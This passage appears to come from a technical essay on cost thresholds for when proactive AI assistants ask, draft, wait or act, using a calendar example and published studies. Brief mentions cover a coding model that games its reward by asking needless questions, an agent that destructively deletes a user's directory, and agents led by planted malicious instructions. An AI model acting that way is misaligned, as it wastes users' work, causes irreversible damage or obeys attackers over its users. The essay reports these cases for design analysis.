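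Users also reduce the number of questions themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although people who like working that way may also be more likely to keep using the product.

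The agent's own questions are mostly of a different kind. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Anthropic had Claude classify why it had stopped, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), compared with 13 percent for clarifying a vague request and 11 percent for asking for approval. A choice between approaches is more likely to change what the agent does next than a request to run one more command. Users also reject 39 percent of plans, and a reply that often changes the action is usually worth more than one that almost never does. One question about a whole plan may therefore be better than 20 about its steps, if the plan mentions the steps that could do harm.

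### Developers' guidance read as thresholds

AI developers also publish qualitative guidance on when their models should ask questions. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

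This is close to the value of information. An action is sensitive to an assumption if the assistant would act differently were the assumption false, which is exactly when an answer can change the decision. The example also implies a high upper threshold for deleting files. But "as appropriate" leaves open how sure the assistant must be and how much of the user's time a question may take, so two developers could follow the same sentence with upper thresholds of 0.80 and 0.99.

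OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. When an assistant is deciding whether to ask, this makes a good estimate of the goal probability more important relative to a rule about when to stop. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

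Anthropic states that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Read literally, that sets a threshold on the goal probability alone, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. Claude Code does take harm into account, since its automated check concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the terms of the calendar example, F is highest for these actions, so they have the highest upper thresholds.

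Neither company's wording specifies the disutility of asking a question, so a designer who builds on their models still has to supply q. Worked examples could narrow the range of readings, but only if they fall near a threshold. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new *Model Spec* is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its examples, so they give a model little help with difficult cases.

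## Waiting, drafting, undoing and forbidding

At a goal probability of 0.80, a calendar assistant that can't ask loses the user 4 minutes on average whether it acts or stays silent. No threshold can reduce that loss, but a draft that the user can check in seconds would cut it to 0.8 minutes. Once the thresholds are roughly right, fine-tuning them gains little, because near a threshold the options on either side are almost equally good. A designer can often save the user more time by changing the options, so that the assistant can wait for better evidence, prepare work without finishing it, or make mistakes that are easier to undo. The designer should also rule out some actions, however likely the user is to want them.

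### Waiting for better evidence

The calculations so far have mostly treated silence as final. But an assistant that says nothing at nine o'clock can still help at ten, when it may know more. Tang and colleagues include this in their comparison:

Advantage of stepping in now = value of the best permitted question, draft or action − value of silence

Both values include what happens later, assuming the assistant keeps choosing well. The value of silence therefore includes the option to watch for more evidence and step in afterwards. If the difference is zero or negative, the assistant stays silent and compares the values again at the next opportunity.

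Suppose the goal probability is 0.60 and there is a 50% chance that the user will answer the colleague's email within the hour, which would settle whether they want an entry. If they don't answer, the assistant has learned nothing and can ask then. The delay loses 0.2 minutes on average, because the user might start typing the entry in the meantime. Waiting therefore loses 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 minutes, compared with 1 minute for asking now, so the assistant should wait.

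The same calculation applies at every goal probability between 0.20 and 0.95, so the assistant shouldn't ask anything yet. The threshold for acting immediately also rises to 0.98. At 0.96, for example, creating the entry immediately loses 0.8 minutes on average, while waiting loses 0.6.

In this example, waiting is better than asking if the loss from delay is less than half a minute, which is the chance of learning the answer while waiting multiplied by the loss from asking. If the meeting starts in 20 minutes, the delay probably loses more than that, so the assistant should ask straight away. Waiting is also pointless if no new evidence is likely to arrive.

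*FLUID* (2026) is a system that guides people through hands-on tasks. When it detects a mistake or a user who seems stuck, it prepares an intervention, which it can then speak, hold or discard as it gets more evidence. The calendar assistant could likewise prepare its question and drop it if the user tells the colleague they can't come.

An assistant may need to predict explicitly what will happen if it does nothing. Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *See, Foresee, Act*, trained a model to decide whether to leave a shop customer alone or approach them in one of four ways, after first predicting the result of each option. The model chose the preferred option in 63.65 percent of 509 test cases, but in only 47.94 percent when the researchers withheld its prediction for leaving the customer alone, even though that option was still available and the instructions still said it was valid. The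 cases were mostly synthetic, and the preferred options came from the dataset's own rules, so the result does not show that real customers would be better served. Removing any one of the five predictions the model was built to compare might also have caused some of the drop.

### Waiting for a better moment

Waiting can also help when no new evidence is coming, because the user may be easier to interrupt later. Horvitz measured how long LookOut's users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. This delay followed an S-shaped curve as messages got longer, staying short for brief messages, rising steeply for medium ones and levelling off for long ones. He plots a sample from one user, in which every delay is under about ten seconds. LookOut timed its offers with a default curve based on several users and could fit a new one to each person. Horvitz did not report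 whether offers timed this way worked better than immediate ones.

A designer can use such a curve to make the utilities depend on time, or simply delay an offer until the user has probably finished reading.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani's *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* studies bounded deferral, a rule under which the system holds an alert until a busy user is free, but delivers it anyway after a set maximum delay. Among 113 office workers, busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average. The paper calculates that, over a working week, waiting up to 4 minutes would have cut the email alerts that arrived during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for another. These figures come from activity logs, so they don't show whether the users would have felt less interrupted. Someone whose computer activity briefly pauses may still be absorbed in a task.

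Suppose a question from the calendar assistant takes 3 minutes of a user's time when they are busy but 1 minute when they are free. The assistant should ask a busy user only if the probability that they want the action is between 0.60 and 0.85, but it should ask a free user if that probability is between 0.20 and 0.95. Waiting a few minutes until the user is free could therefore make many more questions worth asking.

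Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested timing with 15 professional programmers over five days of ordinary work. An assistant offered suggestions for improving their code at three points:

| When the offer appeared | Number of offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the programmer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | Not stated |
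| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the programmer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

This fits the idea that people are more receptive between tasks, though the offers differed in content as well as timing. Someone who has just rejected an AI edit may also be tired of the AI's suggestions, regardless of timing.

Frequent help can also lead people to stop paying attention to it. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulated users who could disengage from an assistant, and found that a policy that chose when to help did better than always helping or never helping. The result follows partly from how they modelled the users, but it gives another reason to include the value of later help when estimating the value of silence.

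### Drafts and partial help

The tentative calendar entry from the earlier calculation is one kind of draft. It takes the user half a minute to approve or 2 minutes to remove. When the assistant can also ask, drafting is the best choice if the probability that the user has the goal is between 0.67 and 0.97.

How much the draft helps depends mainly on whether the assistant can ask. The table gives the minutes lost over 1,000 emails with goal probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1.

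| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant can ask | 875 | 810 |
| Assistant cannot ask | 2,000 | 936 |

If the assistant can't ask, it should draft when the goal probability is between 0.31 and 0.97, which cuts the user's lost time by more than half. If it can ask, drafts mostly replace questions that already took the user fairly little time.

A draft is useful only if it is quick to check. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) sets out a rule that Copilot, a programming assistant, should not show a suggestion if checking and editing it is expected to take longer than writing the code unaided. The test is stricter for the calendar assistant because it can also ask a question. If a draft took more than a minute to check even when it was what the user wanted, asking would always be better.

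Evidence from medicine suggests that designers can easily underestimate how long checking takes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison covering 10,679 replies to patient messages, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply, and wrote longer replies. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the AI's draft for 58 percent of 919 messages, but kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only 43 percent of those cases. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low uptake in live trials and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work.

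These studies involve older models, and a reply to a patient needs more care than a calendar entry. Even so, a designer should measure how long checking takes rather than rely on users' impressions of it.

Users can also miss mistakes in a draft. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note in simulations. It warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A user checking a calendar draft might spot the wrong room but overlook a missing guest. If users approve 10 percent of unwanted drafts, the average loss per unwanted draft rises from 2 minutes to 4.

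Partial help can also be useful when the assistant is unsure about details. In the example of the email that could mean this Thursday or next, the assistant is 97 percent sure that the user wants an entry. Asking "Which Thursday?" and then acting loses 1.6 minutes on average. The assistant could instead add tentative entries for both dates without inviting anyone. If the user needs one minute to choose a date or two minutes to delete both, the average loss is 1.03 minutes. Similarly, when LookOut misread a date, it still opened the calendar at roughly the right place.

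### Making mistakes easier to undo

Suppose an undo button cuts the time lost to an unwanted entry from 20 minutes to 4. The thresholds without drafts become:

| | No undo (F = 20) | Undo (F = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold, without questions | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Lower threshold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Upper threshold | 0.95 | 0.75 |

At a goal probability of 0.85, creating the entry used to lose 3 minutes on average and now loses 0.6, so the assistant no longer needs to ask. If it can also draft, it should ask when the goal probability is up to 0.67, draft between 0.67 and 0.80, and act above 0.80.

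The assistant will now make more mistakes. At the old upper threshold, 1 entry in 20 was unwanted, and at the new one it is 1 in 4. The change is right if each mistake takes only 4 minutes to fix, but that depends on the user noticing it in time. If a quarter of unwanted entries go unnoticed until they take the full 20 minutes to fix, the average F is 8 minutes. The action threshold should then be 0.62 and the upper threshold 0.88.

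Holding the invitations for ten minutes before sending them can make undo more dependable. The user can then cancel before any guest has seen one, and the assistant can withdraw them if new evidence arrives.

### When undo is an illusion

Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives three conditions for truly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

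A sent message fails the last condition, because deleting it does not erase it from the recipients' memories or reverse anything they have done because of it. A payment often fails the condition about outside help, because getting the money back depends on the recipient or the bank. A refund may also leave fees unpaid or a bill overdue.

Mistakes noticed late are harder to reverse because people build on them. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a further legitimate edit, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit every time. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit preserved the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for someone to sort out.

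The same action can also be reversible in one setting and not in another. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. The browsers were set up differently, which may explain part of the difference, but a designer can't infer from the words "close tab" that a draft will survive.

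Rolling back an agent's memory does not necessarily reverse what the agent has done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's own context can always be rolled back, but its changes to the outside world can be only partly reversed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and that even fewer offered a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

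An attempt to undo a mistake can also do more damage than the mistake. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a coding agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to reverse an error.

Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether undo works. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks each action as reversible, possible to compensate for, or irreversible. In a test with 37 people, it increased trust and the sense of control over recovery compared with a chat interface, even though the researchers kept the agent's results the same. The experiment measured how people felt, not whether they made better decisions, though clear labels may well help with that too. A designer should therefore base F on tests of the undo function,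 not on how safe it makes users feel.

### Actions that need permission

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy based on how far an action can be undone:

| What happens afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Act |
| The agent can restore the earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| A further step can make up for the change at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
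| Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Nobody can reverse or make up for the change | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The system treats any unrecognised action as irreversible. This is a sensible default, but assigning actions to categories takes judgment. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of their draft labels with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 actions as harder to undo than the draft had. Reversibility also differs from severity. A one-word thank-you can't be unsent but rarely does harm, whereas an agent that locks a hospital out of its records for an hour could do serious harm even if it then fully restores access.

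The policy does not use the goal probability. Tang and colleagues likewise separate what the user probably wants from what they have allowed. In their model, the agent keeps a record of the actions, objects and purposes the user has approved, and when each approval expires. Only verified consent, a verified change in scope or a withdrawal can alter the record. Even if the agent estimates a 99.9 percent chance that the user would agree to a payment, it has no permission to make it, though it may ask.

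This rule makes sense even if the probability is accurate, because users are entitled to decide some things themselves, and correctly guessing what they would decide does not replace their decision. The rule also protects them when the probability is wrong. A misleading email can make an agent more confident that the user wants a payment made, but it can't add an entry to a properly protected record of permissions.

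Whether an action needs permission can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval before it sends anything to a destination that isn't on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. It would have paused all 29 harmful actions they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. It would have needed 1,904 approvals over 1,209 ordinary runs, nine more than the simpler rule. The whole advantage came from treating web browsing as a possible way to leak data. Because the test used recordings, it couldn't show whether users would have refused the harmful actions.

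If the assistant asked permission every time, users would approve its requests less carefully, so they could instead grant some permissions in advance. For example, a user could let the assistant invite colleagues to internal meetings until the end of the month, but require it to ask before inviting clients. Tang and colleagues recommend separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making irreversible commitments.

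Forbidding an action also burdens the user less if the assistant can still prepare a draft. At a goal probability of 0.99, the user loses 0.2 minutes on average if the assistant sends the invitations and about 0.5 if it prepares a draft, so a ban on sending adds roughly 19 seconds per email. If the assistant could neither draft nor ask, it would have to stay silent, and the user would lose almost 5 minutes.

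### A limit on severe losses

For Tang and colleagues, permission is necessary but not sufficient. An action must also satisfy

Probability that the loss is greater than H ≤ ε

where H is the largest loss the designer is willing to risk and ε is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility only from those that pass both tests. A large benefit cannot make up for failing either one.

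One objection to a fixed cap is that it does not account for how much good an action would do. Suppose an agent could save a user 60 minutes by tidying a shared drive, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying work that took 100,000 minutes, or about ten months. The expected loss is 10 minutes, so the user gains 50 minutes on average, but a cap of 1 in 100,000 forbids the action. It would still forbid the action if it saved a thousand times as much time. The cap also treats a loss just over H the same as one a hundred times larger.

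The best reply is that nobody can be very confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 100 minutes and tidying the drive leaves the user worse off. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, a designer would need about 30,000 similar runs without a loss. An agent that picks the most attractive of many actions also tends to pick ones whose dangers it has underestimated. A strict cap leaves a margin for such errors, and an exaggerated estimate of the benefit can't override it.

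This reply has a weakness, because the cap relies on the agent's own estimate of the probability. An agent that puts a 1 in 1,000 danger at 1 in a million will pass the test. The cap therefore protects users only against errors smaller than its margin. When actions could do severe harm, it is safer for people to decide in advance which kinds to allow, based on evidence from outside the agent. The agent's estimate can then serve as an additional check. People can weigh the benefits in setting these rules and allow exceptions for emergencies. Under Tang and colleagues' test, a user's permission does not lift the cap, so the designer has to provide for such exceptions separately.

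Capping the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe loss, has about a 1 percent chance of causing one that day and a 63 percent chance over 100 days, if the risks are independent. The designer should therefore decide what risk is acceptable over a year and divide it by the number of actions the agent is likely to take in that time to get the cap for each action.

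## Testing the thresholds before and after release

The thresholds depend on estimates of what each error costs, how often users want the action and how reliably they answer questions. A designer can test all of these together by running the assistant on real cases and adding up what its choices cost the user:

1. Record every decision opportunity, including those where the assistant stays silent.
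2. Find out for each one whether the user wanted the action.
3. Calculate the average cost under the chosen weights.
4. Calculate what the user would have lost if the assistant had always acted, always asked or always stayed silent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the plausible range of weights.

Before release, the designer can run the assistant in the background while the software records what the assistant would have done. After release, the designer can repeat the test on real use, although it is then harder to find out what users wanted.

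### Recording every opportunity

The designer should decide in advance what counts as an opportunity. For the calendar assistant, it could be every email the user opens. A designer who collects only emails that propose meetings will hardly ever see the assistant ask a needless question.

For each opportunity to act, Tang and colleagues recommend recording what the assistant could observe, which actions it was allowed to take, how confident it was and what it chose. The record should also include whether the user saw, accepted, rejected or undid the result, and how the task turned out. If the assistant chooses partly at random, the software should store the probability it had of making that choice.

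Simple accuracy is a poor measure when users rarely want help. If they want an entry for 1 email in 100, an assistant that never does anything is right 99 percent of the time. Counting wrong actions and missed help separately is better. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that many models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both.

As with calibration, the mix of test cases should match real use. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, tested assistants for group conversations on 1,622 moments that called for a comment and 1,622 that called for silence. An even split is reasonable for comparing models, but it can make an assistant look much better than it will be in use. Suppose an assistant offers help in 90 percent of cases where users want it and 10 percent of cases where they don't. Users would want 90 percent of its offers in a balanced test, but only half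 if they wanted help with just 1 email in 10.

### A test on 100 emails

Suppose users review 100 emails and mark those for which they wanted a calendar entry. As before, a wrong action loses the user 20 minutes, missed help loses 5 and a question takes 1, so the thresholds are 0.20 for asking and 0.95 for acting.

| Stated goal probability | Emails | Entries users wanted | Assistant's choice | Minutes lost |
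|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 40 | 3 | Stay silent | 15 |
| 0.20 to 0.95 | 35 | 20 | Ask | 35 |
| Above 0.95 | 25 | 23 | Act | 40 |

Users lose 90 minutes in total, or 0.9 minutes per email. The next table compares this total with those of the three simple policies and of a policy that keeps the lower threshold but never acts without asking. It gives the total minutes lost for three values of F, the loss from a wrong action.

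| Policy | F = 10 | F = 20 | F = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current thresholds | 70 | 90 | 170 |
| Silent below 0.20, otherwise ask | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always ask | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always stay silent | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Always act | 540 | 1,080 | 3,240 |

With F at 20, the current thresholds are only slightly better than asking about every email. The weak point is the group above 0.95, where users did not want 2 of the 25 entries, an error rate of 8 percent when it should be below 5. Asking about those 25 emails would have taken 25 minutes, while the two mistakes took users 40 minutes.

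Asking is better here whenever a wrong action takes more than 12.5 minutes to fix, so a rough estimate of F is enough. The time a question takes matters more, because acting would be better if a question took more than 1.6 minutes.

However, two mistakes are very little evidence. The 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from about 1 to 26 percent, and if users had wanted one more of those entries, the current thresholds would have done better. The assistant should ask about these emails while the designer collects more cases.

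### Comparing policies when the cost ratio is disputed

Doctors often disagree about how many unnecessary treatments are worth accepting to avoid missing one illness. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to evaluate predictions without settling that question first, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For an assistant that can only act or stay silent, their measure is

Net benefit = (right actions − wrong actions × F/M) / number of cases

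F/M is the odds at the action threshold. If F, the loss from a wrong action, is 20 and M, the loss from missed help, is 5, each wrong action cancels out four right ones. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this weighting to the exchange rate a merchant needs to work out the profit when earning in one currency and spending in another.

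Always staying silent has a net benefit of zero. The table applies the formula at each threshold to the same 100 emails, using illustrative counts for an assistant that can't ask.

| Action threshold | F/M | Right actions | Wrong actions | Net benefit per 100 emails | If it always acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 43 | 17 | 38.75 | 32.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 30 | −8 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 32 | 5 | 12 | −170 |
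| 0.95 | 19 | 23 | 2 | −15 | −980 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the assistant does as much good as 12 right actions with no mistakes. Multiplying 12 by M gives 60 minutes saved per 100 emails compared with silence. At 0.95, its two mistakes cancel out 38 right actions, so users would be better off without it.

A decision curve plots these net benefits against the threshold, with one line for each policy. This assistant beats both simple policies whether a wrong action is as bad as missed help or four times as bad, so two people who hold those different views can still agree to let it act. Someone who thinks a wrong action is 19 times as bad should not let it act.

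The designer has to choose a reasonable range of thresholds based on how much harm each kind of error does, then check whether the assistant's policy is the best one across that range. Vickers and colleagues call it a fundamental misunderstanding to pick the threshold where the net benefit curve is highest. In the table, net benefit is highest at 0.20 only because that row assumes wrong actions do little harm.

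Net benefit also reveals bad calibration, which measures of ranking don't detect. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, dividing every predicted cancer risk by 10 leaves patients in the same order, but a man with a 40 percent risk would be told his risk is 4 percent and would probably decline a biopsy he needs.

Vickers and colleagues argue that people should generally choose the option with the best expected result, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. For example, someone hurrying home should take the bus that has been faster on average. This supports asking, for now, about the 25 emails above 0.95.

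The usual formula does not cover assistants that can ask the user a question. For these, the designer can plot the minutes lost under each policy against F, using totals like those in the earlier table.

### PRISM and its test results

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an assistant around a cost-based threshold. PRISM estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer. It makes the offer if

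Probability of acceptance ≥ F/(F + probability of need × M)

With the calendar costs, the threshold is 0.80 if the user certainly needs help and 0.89 if there is an even chance they do. When the probability of acceptance is close to the threshold, the model reasons longer before deciding. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on selected judgments by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

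One test used 233 clips from ProactiveBench, a public collection of recorded computer activity during coding, writing and daily life. The false-alarm rate in this test is the percentage of offers that users would not have wanted.

| System | Wanted help it offered (%) | Offers that were unwanted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system trained for ProactiveBench | 100 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B without PRISM's training | 73.8 | 26.7 |
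| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1 | 27.6 |
| PRISM | 98.9 | 22.9 |

Much of the fall from 50 to 23 percent may come from using a newer model, so it may be weaker support for cost-based thresholds than it appears. Qwen3-8B was already at 27 percent before the special training, although it missed about a quarter of the wanted help.

PRISM also hardly ever stayed silent. The only counts for 233 clips that match its published percentages are 231 offers of help, 178 of them wanted, and two silences, both mistaken. An assistant that offered help every time would have scored about the same. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1 stayed silent 16 times and was right 13 of those times. PRISM's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to come from making offers that people would be more likely to accept, which is useful but doesn't show that PRISM can identify when to stay silent.

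Fu and colleagues also compared three thresholds on the model before its special training. F1, a score out of 100, combines the share of wanted help the model offered with the share of its offers that were wanted.

| Threshold | Wanted help it offered (%) | Offers that were unwanted (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92.4 | 28.2 | 80.7 |
| Based on costs | 38.5 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Based on costs and need | 72.4 | 31.7 | 70.3 |

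The fixed threshold had a higher F1 score than both cost-based ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, which is plausible. F1 is also the wrong score for this comparison, because it ignores the costs that the cost-based thresholds were meant to reflect.

There may be a simpler explanation. The paper's appendix gives the formula in the code as

Probability of need × M/(F + probability of need × M)

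This is 1 minus the formula above, so it wrongly makes the assistant more hesitant when failing to help would be worse. The comparison's results fit this reversed version. With the correct formula and the same costs, including need can only raise the threshold, so the model should make the same number of offers or fewer. But the published percentages imply that it made 123 offers with need included and 62 without.

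Other results fit the correct formula. When Fu and colleagues weighted false alarms more heavily relative to missed help, the trained model offered less of the wanted help. It is therefore unclear which formula produced which results, so the comparison is weak evidence about calibration. A designer can catch this kind of error by raising M in a test and checking that the assistant steps in more often.

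Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, decided by majority vote whether the user needed help and would accept it. This could favour PRISM, which learned from DeepSeek-R1. To check, Fu and colleagues had seven volunteers label 229 events, and the models agreed with the volunteers' majority 89 percent of the time. By the volunteers' labels, 25.9 percent of PRISM's offers were unwanted, compared with 29.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. The model judges don't seem to have created PRISM's advantage, but the volunteers judged recorded events, and an offer that looks helpful in a recording can still annoy someone who is trying to work.

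### Silence leaves no feedback

Usage records show the offers that users rejected but seldom show the help that users wanted but didn't get. In the 100-email test, users went back and marked the entries they wanted. In ordinary use, the designer would see the two unwanted entries and the answers to 35 questions, but the records for the 40 emails on which the assistant stayed silent would look much the same whether users had wanted 3 entries from them or 20.

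An assistant that learns only from this record will tend to become too quiet, because nothing corrects it when it wrongly stays silent. Tang and colleagues add that learning from acceptance favours moments when people readily say yes, and may overlook other people who would have benefited.

When users do a task themselves, that can be a sign that they needed help with it, as when LookOut's users opened the calendar after reading a message. ProAgentBench, a test set built from a month of computer logs, similarly treats the moments when people turned to a language model as the moments when they needed help. Such signs miss the users who most needed the assistant, those who forgot about a meeting altogether.

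**Random offers.** The assistant can occasionally ask when it would normally stay silent. Suppose it would stay silent on 400 of 1,000 emails, but asks about 40 of them chosen at random. If users want 3 of the 40 entries, the estimated share wanted is 7.5 percent, well below the lower threshold of 20 percent. The questions take 40 minutes and save 15 minutes of typing, so users lose 25 minutes overall. With only 40 answers, the true share could be from about 2 to 20 percent.

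Tang and colleagues suggest going further with micro-randomised trials, in which an assistant randomly gives or withholds help at each suitable moment. The designer can then compare outcomes with and without the help, instead of relying on whether people accepted it. Tang and colleagues would allow this only with ethics approval and safeguards, and only where nobody yet knows which choice is better. The calendar assistant could randomise questions or drafts, but it should never send invitations at random, so the trials would leave the riskiest actions untested.

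**Recorded probabilities.** If the software stores how likely the assistant was to make each choice, the designer can estimate how a different policy would have done on the same cases. Each case gets a weight:

Weight = new policy's probability of the recorded choice / old policy's probability of that choice

Averaging the results with these weights gives the estimate. Suppose the assistant asked about a random tenth of 200 emails with stated goal probabilities between 0.10 and 0.20, and users said yes to 5 of the 20 questions. Under a policy of always asking, each question has a weight of 10, so asking about all 200 emails would take 200 minutes. The answers suggest that users wanted 50 of the 200 entries, so always staying silent would lose them 250 minutes. Asking looks better, and the stated probabilities look too low, but with one fewer yes the two policies would tie.

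This method can't evaluate a choice the old policy never made, because there are no cases to weight. It can also go wrong if an unrecorded factor affected both the assistant's choices and the results. It becomes much less precise when one decision affects the next, because the weights must then be multiplied. Ten decisions with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of 1,024, so a few sequences can determine the whole estimate.

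At the end of the week, the assistant could show the user a few emails it stayed silent about and ask whether an entry would have helped. This can reveal forgotten meetings. But users may not remember how busy they were, and someone who has since missed a meeting will naturally say they wanted a reminder. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. A designer can check for these problems by comparing the answers with answers to random questions asked at the time.

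### Using acceptance as the reward

Some developers train a model directly on whether users accept its suggestions, which can build a threshold into the model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes this approach for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor. In the basic scheme, the model gains 0.75 points when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when they reject it, and gets zero for staying silent. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. This matches the formula for the action threshold with F at 0.25 and M at 0.75, so the scheme treats missed help as three times as bad as an unwanted suggestion.

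The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. This is encouraging evidence from a product that handles over 400 million requests a day. However, the figures come from the company that sells the product, and they do not measure whether programmers finished their work sooner.

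Acceptance is also easy to increase without helping anyone. A model could suggest only the last few characters of a line, which the programmer would accept but could have typed in a second. Jackson and colleagues say their actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size. A programmer may also accept a longer suggestion that takes more time to fix than it saves. The designer should therefore check how much of the accepted work users keep and how long the whole task takes.

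A reward can also encourage too many questions. Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, with a reward based partly on the edits the model made. The company reports that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. If asking carries no penalty, q is zero and the upper threshold, 1 − q/F, rises to 1. The reward then gives the model no reason to act while there is any doubt.

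### Trials with real users

A trial can reveal problems that don't show up in recorded cases. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested an assistant that gave advice during a game. Four of the ten players complained that it interrupted them, for instance by commenting while they were still placing a piece of track. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they asked for it. Scoring only the quality of the advice would not have revealed this problem.

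In the five-day trial by Kuo and colleagues, the 15 programmers took an average of 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions they hadn't requested, compared with 101 seconds for replies they had. Unrequested help may be easier to use, but people probably ask for help with harder problems. The programmers rated the feature 72.8 out of 100 for usability, with a 95 percent interval from 64 to 82. Neither result shows whether the feature improved their code.

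Evidence about long-term effects is scarcer still. Tang and colleagues examined 13 studies and test sets for proactive assistants. One followed 1,508 students using an assistant in class for a semester, but the records were anonymous, so the researchers could not track how individual students changed. Another tested different versions of an assistant on the same people, but it had only 12 participants and lasted about an hour. None of the 13 could show whether an assistant's interventions left people better off over the long term.

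A designer can test the new thresholds by randomly assigning some users to them and leaving the rest on the old ones. Randomising by user is better than randomising by email when a mistake could affect how someone responds to later questions or whether they keep using the assistant. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, even those who turned the assistant off, and should last long enough for people to get used to the new thresholds.

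Tests need a comparison group even if the assistant predicts problems accurately. Tang and colleagues cite work on an "intervention paradox", in which a system that was good at predicting failure still lowered the overall success rate. Stepping in can rescue a failing task, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded.

### Finding the cause of a problem

The same complaint can have several causes, and changing a threshold fixes only some of them. The table uses the calendar assistant's thresholds.

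| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users dismiss many questions | The lower threshold is too low, or questions arrive when users are busy | The share of yes answers just above 0.20, and whether users dismiss fewer questions between tasks |
| Users often undo actions | The assistant is overconfident, or F is too low | The share of unwanted entries above 0.95, and how long repairs take. Frequent undos may be acceptable if each takes seconds |
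| Users do by hand what the assistant could have done | The lower threshold is too high, the stated probabilities are too low, or the assistant lacks permission | The probability it gave to those emails, and the answers to random questions |
| Users say yes to almost every question | The upper threshold is too high, or users approve without reading | Whether users still say yes to a harmless entry they clearly don't want |
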